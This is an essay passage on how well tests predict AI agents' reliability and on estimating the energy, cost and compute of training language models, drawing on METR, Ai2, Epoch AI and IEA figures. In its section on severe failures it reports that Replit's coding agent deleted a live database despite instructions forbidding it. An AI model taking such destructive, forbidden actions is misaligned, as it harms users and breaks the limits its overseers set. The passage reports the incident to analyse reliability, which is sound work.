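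Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. Jonas Moss estimates in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard for a model as an ordinary task 4.7 times as long. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can reproduce METR's curve exactly whenever the task length at 80% success is at most a quarter of the length at 50% success. Opus 4.5 meets this condition, with a ratio of 0.09. The data are therefore evidence against a single failure rate for all tasks, but they cannot show whether the rate is constant within each task.

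Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these explanations. If differences between tasks cause the pattern, two attempts at one task should agree more often than by chance. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no evidence that the risk falls during a task. For the five strongest models in the older dataset, the results even suggested that it rises, as it would if early mistakes caused later ones. The conclusion depends on assumptions that can't be tested with these data, and in the newer dataset it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. Stopping the same task at several points would be a more direct test.

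For someone deciding whether to use an agent, the choice of curve matters most at high reliability. If we assume a constant risk, the 50% length for Opus 4.5 implies a 99% length of about four minutes. METR's curve, drawn through both reported lengths, gives about seven seconds. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% lengths are a twentieth of those from METR's type of curve, although the two fit the data about equally well. METR doesn't publish a 99% length because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

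### From test results to real work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 experts and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, warns that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. One reason is that tests are tidier than real work. METR's tasks, for example, have clear instructions, and a program checks the results. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result.

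In a small study from August 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 programming tasks from real open-source projects. Its code passed the automated tests 38% of the time, but none of the work that the researchers reviewed was ready to use. Some of it lacked documentation or proper tests. In March 2026, METR reported a similar gap for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written solutions that passed the benchmark's tests.

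A model's reliability in use also depends on the people using it. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave nearly 1,300 members of the public descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. When language models were given the full descriptions directly, they identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group who used whatever other sources they liked. Users left out important details and sometimes ignored good suggestions, which a test of the model alone could not have revealed.

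The models in these studies are now old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models. The gaps between test and use are more likely to persist, because they come from what the tests leave out. Results in use can also be better than those in tests. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite being unreliable because a programmer reviews their output. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a good assistant but is too unreliable to issue refunds unsupervised.

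Severe failures are the hardest to predict from a test. Rabanser and colleagues list several, including one in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. They also show that faults in a test can make an agent look worse than it is. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, and accuracy rose considerably when Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out.

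### How engineers certify a system

The American aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Testing alone could not establish this, since it would take three billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop for over 300 years. Engineers instead combine tests of parts with a model of how the parts work together. Suppose a control system has two channels, either of which can fly the aircraft, and each fails about once in 30,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both channels will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers can test each channel long enough to support its failure rate, and they can give physical reasons for independence, such as separate power supplies. They could not assume independence for two copies of a language model, because the copies are likely to make the same mistakes.

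Physical models also let engineers infer the results of many tests from one. Aircraft makers test a wing at 150% of the greatest load they expect it to meet. They know from mechanics that a wing that survives this will also survive smaller loads of the same kind, although they have to examine metal fatigue separately. For language models, success on a harder task does not guarantee success on an easier one. A commenter on the Opus 4.5 result noted that the model completed about half of the tasks lasting 4 to 16 hours but only a quarter of those lasting 2 to 4. The shorter tasks were few and mostly about cybersecurity. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR's suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long.

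### The comparison with drugs

The best argument that testing can be enough comes from medicine. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without knowing exactly how it works. Regulators approve a drug because randomised trials show that it helps patients without causing unacceptable harm. By the same reasoning, a developer could use tests to show that a model is reliable, without explaining how it works.

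A model needs retesting more often than a drug, because a drug stays the same for decades, while developers update models every few months and may also change the instructions and tools around them. Results from last spring's version are weak evidence about this autumn's. This is less of a problem than it might seem, because rerunning 300 automated tests is far quicker and cheaper than repeating a clinical trial. A company that uses a model only to sort invoices could draw 300 of last month's invoices at random, have someone check how the model sorted them, and repeat the test after each update.

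Open-ended use is a more serious difficulty. A general assistant may get requests about anything, and people find new uses for it after release, so developers have no fixed set of requests to sample from. A drug, by contrast, has a stated dose and purpose, and researchers can recruit people like those who will take it. Developers can monitor use after release, as regulators do with drugs, but they will discover rare failures only after the failures have happened to someone.

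Drug testing also relies on mechanisms more than the lithium example suggests. Grapefruit juice blocks an enzyme in the gut that breaks down many medicines. Once pharmacologists knew this, they could predict which other drugs might reach dangerous levels in people who drink it, without waiting for a trial of each. Nobody has found a comparable mechanism in language models that would predict how a new tool will affect an agent, so a developer who adds one has to test the combination.

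## Estimating energy and cost

Once a team has chosen a model's size and training text, it can forecast the energy and cost of the training run fairly well, because both depend on the amount of arithmetic and the hardware used. Forecasting is much harder before anyone has made those choices, for example when a government asks how much electricity AI will use in 2030.

### From arithmetic to electricity

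The estimate uses three formulas:

chip-hours = FLOP / (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

energy = chip-hours × power per chip × overhead

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that it achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time moving data or waiting for each other. Overhead covers the other server components, the network and the cooling.

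Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024, is a good test because Meta published most of the figures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the training compute as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the utilisation as 41% on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip can do at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the first formula gives

3.8 × 10²⁵ / (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.41 × 3,600) ≈ 26 million GPU-hours

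Meta reported 30.84 million, so the estimate is 16% too low. The chips did no useful training for a little under 10% of the elapsed time, which accounts for more than half of the gap.

The chip's maximum rated power is 700 watts. At that power, 30.84 million GPU-hours use 21.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh) before overhead. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) multiplies the chips' energy by 1.74 for the other equipment and by 1.2 for cooling and power losses. Those factors put the Llama run at about 45 GWh, roughly what 4,000 American homes use in a year. Meta's data centres may have had a different overhead.

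*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that renting a similar chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At those prices, the run cost between $46 million and $93 million. Electricity is a small part of that, since 45 GWh at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $3.6 million.

These estimates don't require a theory of learning, because the energy used in training doesn't depend on what the model learns. If all the words in the training text had been shuffled, the model would have been ruined but the electricity bill would have been the same.

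### Guessing utilisation and power

Outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining at two Chinese companies. For the Llama run, assuming 35% would have given an estimate of 30.5 million GPU-hours, almost exactly the reported figure, but assuming 15% would have given 71 million. A developer can estimate it better. Meta's engineers, for example, built a tool that projected how fast training would run under different ways of dividing the work among the chips.

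Utilisation differs considerably between developers. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that pretraining Ai2's more recent 32-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3, took 1.05 million GPU-hours on H100 chips. That implies a utilisation of about 28%. A forecaster who assumed Llama's 41% would have expected about 720,000 GPU-hours, almost a third too few.

Ai2 also measured its chips' power draw several times a second. The average in this run was about 649 watts, so assuming 700 watts would have overstated the energy by only 8%. Including overhead, pretraining used 1.42 GWh.

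The same assumptions fail for RL. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model processed about 5.2 million tokens per GPU-hour, while the RL stage of its reasoning version processed about 195,000, or 27 times fewer. RL needs roughly ten operations per parameter for each token instead of six, but that accounts for only a factor of 1.7. The remaining factor of 16 comes mostly from lower utilisation, which works out at about 2%.

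The model generates its attempts one token at a time, which uses a chip's arithmetic units poorly, and the attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The chips that update the parameters were idle about 75% of the time while they waited for attempts. They drew only 130 to 220 watts, so a forecast based on 700 watts would be more than three times their actual draw. Estimates for other developers are just as uncertain. Denain and Wu give the utilisation in RL as 5–20% in one place and 1–10% in another.

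### Interruptions

In a large run, every chip waits for the others at each step, so one failure can stop them all. Over 54 days of pretraining, the Llama run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these, for maintenance or changes to the settings. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Faults in the GPUs or their memory caused 58.7% of the unexpected stops. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and significant work by staff was needed only three times.

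Each failure loses the time spent restarting and the time spent training since the model was last saved. If these add up to 15 minutes and a failure occurs every 3.1 hours, the run loses about 8% of its time. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips would fail every half hour and lose about half its time, unless engineers made recovery much faster.

That proportion is only a rough guide. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for Meta's jobs on 1,024 GPUs. At that rate, a job on sixteen times as many GPUs should fail about every 30 minutes, but the Llama run went about six times longer between failures. Failure rates evidently differ a lot between clusters, so a planner needs records from the cluster that will do the training.

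Engineers can also reduce the work lost in each failure. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) compares two large training runs about a month apart. In the first, going back to old saved copies of the model wasted a substantial amount of training. In the second, which trained a model with 123 billion parameters, the engineers saved copies more often, made sure a job saved its current state before they stopped it, and lost less work.

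Some faults slow a run without stopping it. *TrainMover* cites measurements in which competing programs and network trouble slowed training by 35% on average. Llama's training speed also varied by 1–2% over the day because the chips slowed down in the midday heat.

Most of these losses come from hardware problems that a theory of learning would not change. The exception is a rollback after a loss spike, since a better theory of stability might prevent the spike.

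### Experiments and failed runs

The largest omission from most estimates is everything that happens before the final run. Ai2 counted the GPU-hours for the whole Olmo 3 family, including small test models, discarded data mixtures and failed runs:

| Stage | Total GPU-hours | Share used for development |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.07 million | 68.5% |
| Middle stages and choice of data mix | 2.48 million | 97.5% |
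| Fine-tuning | 0.30 million | 92.9% |
| Preference tuning | 0.07 million | 97.1% |
| RL | 1.41 million | 91.9% |
| All stages | 8.34 million | 82.2% |

The final runs used 1.95 GWh of the project's total of about 12.3 GWh, which also includes about 2 GWh for generating artificial training data on a supercomputer.

*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) covers Ai2's earlier models, for which development took only about half of the compute. Ai2 attributes the increase since then to the extra stages after pretraining, each of which needs its own experiments.

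Commercial developers don't publish such counts, but two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending on compute when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu, of the research institute Epoch AI, used the training compute of the companies' released models to estimate that final runs made up 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. For OpenAI in 2024, Epoch AI estimated 9.6%, or about $500 million out of $5 billion.

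These shares are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on a video model whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. The totals also include basic research and models that the companies never released, so they are not the development cost of a single model. They also measure money, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Still, the estimates agree with Ai2's direct count that final runs are a minority. On these figures, a research programme costs between 4 and 10 times as much as its final run.

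The lack of theory affects this part of the cost. Teams run many of these experiments because nobody can calculate which learning rate or data mix will work. But teams also choose how many experiments to run, and a team with twice the budget may test twice as many ideas.

### An estimate 88 times too high

In 2019, Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated that an architecture search at Google would have emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide on standard chips in an average American data centre. In the search, a program had trained about 15,000 variants of the transformer to find a more efficient one, the Evolved Transformer.

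Two years later, a group that included everyone who had run the search published the actual figure. It was 3.2 tonnes, as Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, report. Their appendices show where the difference came from:

| | Outside estimate | Actual search | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained in each trial | large transformer | smaller version | 2.3 times too high |
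| Tokens per update | 32,768, on 8 chips | 4,096, on 1 chip | 8 times too high |
| Chip | Nvidia P100 | Google TPU v2 | 3.3 times too high |
| Cooling and power overhead | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.4 times too high |
| Emissions per kilowatt-hour | 0.423 kg | 0.431 kg | 2% too low |

Multiplied together, these come to about 86, and rounding accounts for the difference from 88.

Only the first two rows reflect mistakes about what Google had done. The search had compared designs on a small task, but Strubell and colleagues assumed that it had used the full-size one. Together, these mistakes made the estimate 18.7 times too high. Patterson and colleagues admit that the original paper had scattered the necessary details over several sections. The other rows reflect the decision to estimate emissions for an average data centre, which was reasonable because Google had not published its own figures.

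Some newspapers then made things worse by reporting the search's emissions as those of training a single model. Google could reuse the result of the search, the Evolved Transformer, in later models. Patterson and colleagues calculate that using it in just one of them, a chatbot called Meena, saved 48.5 tonnes, 15 times what the search had emitted.

Outside estimates are much more accurate when the estimator knows what was run and on which chips. Patterson and colleagues compared their own figures for several models with results from two public calculators. One calculator's results ranged from 0.53 to 1.64 times their figures, and the other's from 0.91 to 2.42 times. So the factor of 88 mostly reflects the information used in the estimate rather than the method. Strubell later co-wrote *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, which relies on measurements from inside the project.

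### The European disclosure rule

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers who release new general-purpose models in the EU to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must give this documentation to regulators on request, but they don't have to publish it. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

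If a developer doesn't know the energy consumption, the Act allows an estimate based on the computing resources used, so the formulas above are enough to comply. On the form in the EU's voluntary code of practice, the developer gives the training energy in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures, and describes the method. It may enter "N/A" if its chip or cloud supplier has withheld critical information, but must then say what is missing.

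The EU has not prescribed a method of measurement. One developer might count only the chips and another the whole data centre, so their figures can differ by a factor of two even if both report honestly. Meta's published emissions for the Llama run, for example, come to 0.41 kg for each kilowatt-hour that the chips would use at full power. This is close to the average for American electricity, so Meta probably left out most of the other equipment.

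The Act also doesn't mention experiments, so a developer could probably report only the final run. For Olmo 3, that would leave out more than four-fifths of the total. Ai2 recommends that developers report each stage separately and give development compute as a multiple of the final run's. Even a rough multiple would help outsiders more than a third significant figure for the final run.

### How much compute an ability will need

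Investors and regulators often ask how much compute it will take to build a model that can do a particular job. Information about chips can't answer this, because the answer depends on what training will produce. For example, the two formulas for RL progress can fit the same early results, yet one may predict that training can reach a score above the other's maximum.

Training methods also improve, so the same ability takes less compute each year. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over three years, the requirement would fall by a factor of 23 at the central rate, 6 at the slow end of the interval and almost 150 at the fast end. A planner who assumed the slow rate would set aside about 25 times as much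 compute as one who assumed the fast rate. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues used a scale that combined many benchmarks and found faster progress, though the result was broadly consistent with earlier estimates.

The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on the size of the model. Earlier work implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models and estimated the effect of the rest, but could account for a gain of less than 100 times. They concluded that much of the remaining gain came from changes that save more compute in larger models, mainly the move to transformers.

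Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although forecasters had assumed that each flagship model would use more than the last. OpenAI had found that it could gain more from the stages after pretraining, and applying them to a larger model would have taken extra time. The total compute used to develop GPT-5 was probably still higher, since OpenAI's research spending on compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI expected the next flagship to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. These are all outside estimates, because OpenAI has not published the figures.

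RL makes the final run harder to define and to forecast. After the training stages they share, the reasoning version of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took 17 times as much energy to train as the version that answers directly. That was only about 7% of the energy used for pretraining, but Ai2 expects the proportion to grow as models learn to carry out long tasks with tools.

A developer can also use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed to answer queries, or the reverse. Suppose training takes 10% of a model's lifetime energy and answering queries takes 90%. Patterson and colleagues point out that doubling the training energy is worthwhile if it cuts the energy per answer by 20%, because total energy use then falls by 8%. Another developer might train less and let the model reason for longer on each question. Developers can therefore use quite different amounts of training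 compute to reach the same ability, depending on how many people will use the model.

The longer each query is, the fewer it takes to match the electricity used in training. If a simple answer takes 0.3 watt-hours, about 150 billion answers use as much electricity as the whole Llama run. If an agent's task takes 100 times as much, 1.5 billion tasks use the same amount. At a billion requests a day, that would take five months with simple answers and a day and a half with agent tasks.

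### National and world electricity forecasts

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, forecasts electricity use for all data centres, including those that do no AI work. In April 2025, the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimated their consumption at 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024 and projected 945 TWh for 2030. Its update a year later, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, estimated 485 TWh for 2025 and projected 950 TWh for 2030.

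Consumption grew by 17% in 2025, which the IEA says was in line with its projection. Steady growth from 415 to 945 TWh would have given about 476 TWh in 2025, only 2% below the later estimate of 485 TWh. The forecast was close, but this is a weak test because it covers only one year, and data centres that opened in 2025 were already under construction when the IEA made the forecast. The 485 TWh figure is also uncertain, since nobody meters all the world's data centres, and the IEA acknowledges substantial uncertainty about present consumption.

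The forecast for 2030 barely changed even though the AI industry grew rapidly. Five technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the IEA expects this spending to rise by another 75% in 2026. Major AI providers reported three times as many active users as a year before. Electricity use by data centres built for AI rose by 50% in 2025, twice the average rate the IEA projects for them up to 2030.

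*Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) explains that shortages are holding growth back. Developers have to wait years for gas turbines, transformers and grid connections, and memory for AI chips is also scarce. So in the short run, the forecast depends mainly on how much equipment factories can deliver and how fast utilities can connect it. The IEA's model starts from industry projections of server shipments, not from what AI systems will be able to do.

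Longer-term forecasts depend more on demand and efficiency, and their range is much wider. The IEA's 2025 report gave four cases for 2035. If companies adopt AI slowly and hit local bottlenecks, data centres use about 700 TWh. If adoption and construction both speed up, data centres use over 1,700 TWh. The base case is a little under 1,200 TWh, and faster gains in efficiency would lower it to about 970 TWh.

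National forecasts vary for similar reasons. In the IEA's central projection from 2025, electricity use by American data centres grows from about 185 TWh in 2024 to 425 TWh in 2030, which implies roughly 320 TWh in 2028. That is just below the range of 325 to 580 TWh that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory gave for 2028 in a December 2024 report.

The past gives some reason for caution about high forecasts. Patterson and colleagues cite a study that found the world's data centres used only 6% more energy than in 2010, although their computing capacity had grown by 550%. More efficient equipment had offset almost all the growth. Efficiency is improving even faster now, and the IEA says that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. But total consumption is rising this time, partly because people now use video generators and agents, which can need hundreds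 or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer.

Better forecasts of frontier training runs would do little to narrow these ranges. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, and finds those developers' compute use hard to measure from outside.

### What better theory could save

A theory of training would do little to improve estimates of the energy and cost of a training run whose design is already fixed, because the main unknowns are utilisation, faults and facts the developer keeps private. It could greatly improve estimates of the compute needed for a new ability. It would help forecast world electricity use only indirectly, by showing which uses of AI are likely to become practical. Forecasters would still have to guess how many people will want those uses and how many chips factories will make.

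Mechanistic understanding might also save compute. μP reduced the compute needed for tuning, and CompleteP and Muon cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by about a tenth to a half, depending on the test. These savings are useful but small compared with the 23-fold improvement that three years of general progress would bring at Ho's central rate.

Olmo 3 gives an idea of how much compute better theory could still save. A reliable formula for the learning rate in fine-tuning would have spared the team three of its four trials on the large model, or about 27,000 GPU-hours, which is 0.3% of the project's total. Experiments with the middle stages and the data mix used 2.4 million GPU-hours, or 29%. Theorists know less about data than about learning rates, but a theory that predicted the effect of a data mix well enough to make half of these experiments unnecessary would have saved over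 40 times as much as the learning-rate formula.

Trial and error can also save energy. An architecture search found the Evolved Transformer, which reduced the energy needed to train Meena. A theory's savings should therefore be compared with those from a search that uses little energy, but no one has measured how much more a theory would save than a well-run search.

Savings on each training run also don't necessarily lower the total. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose even though the final training run for its flagship model apparently shrank. While chips are scarce, a developer that needs half as many for one model will probably use the rest to train another or answer more queries.
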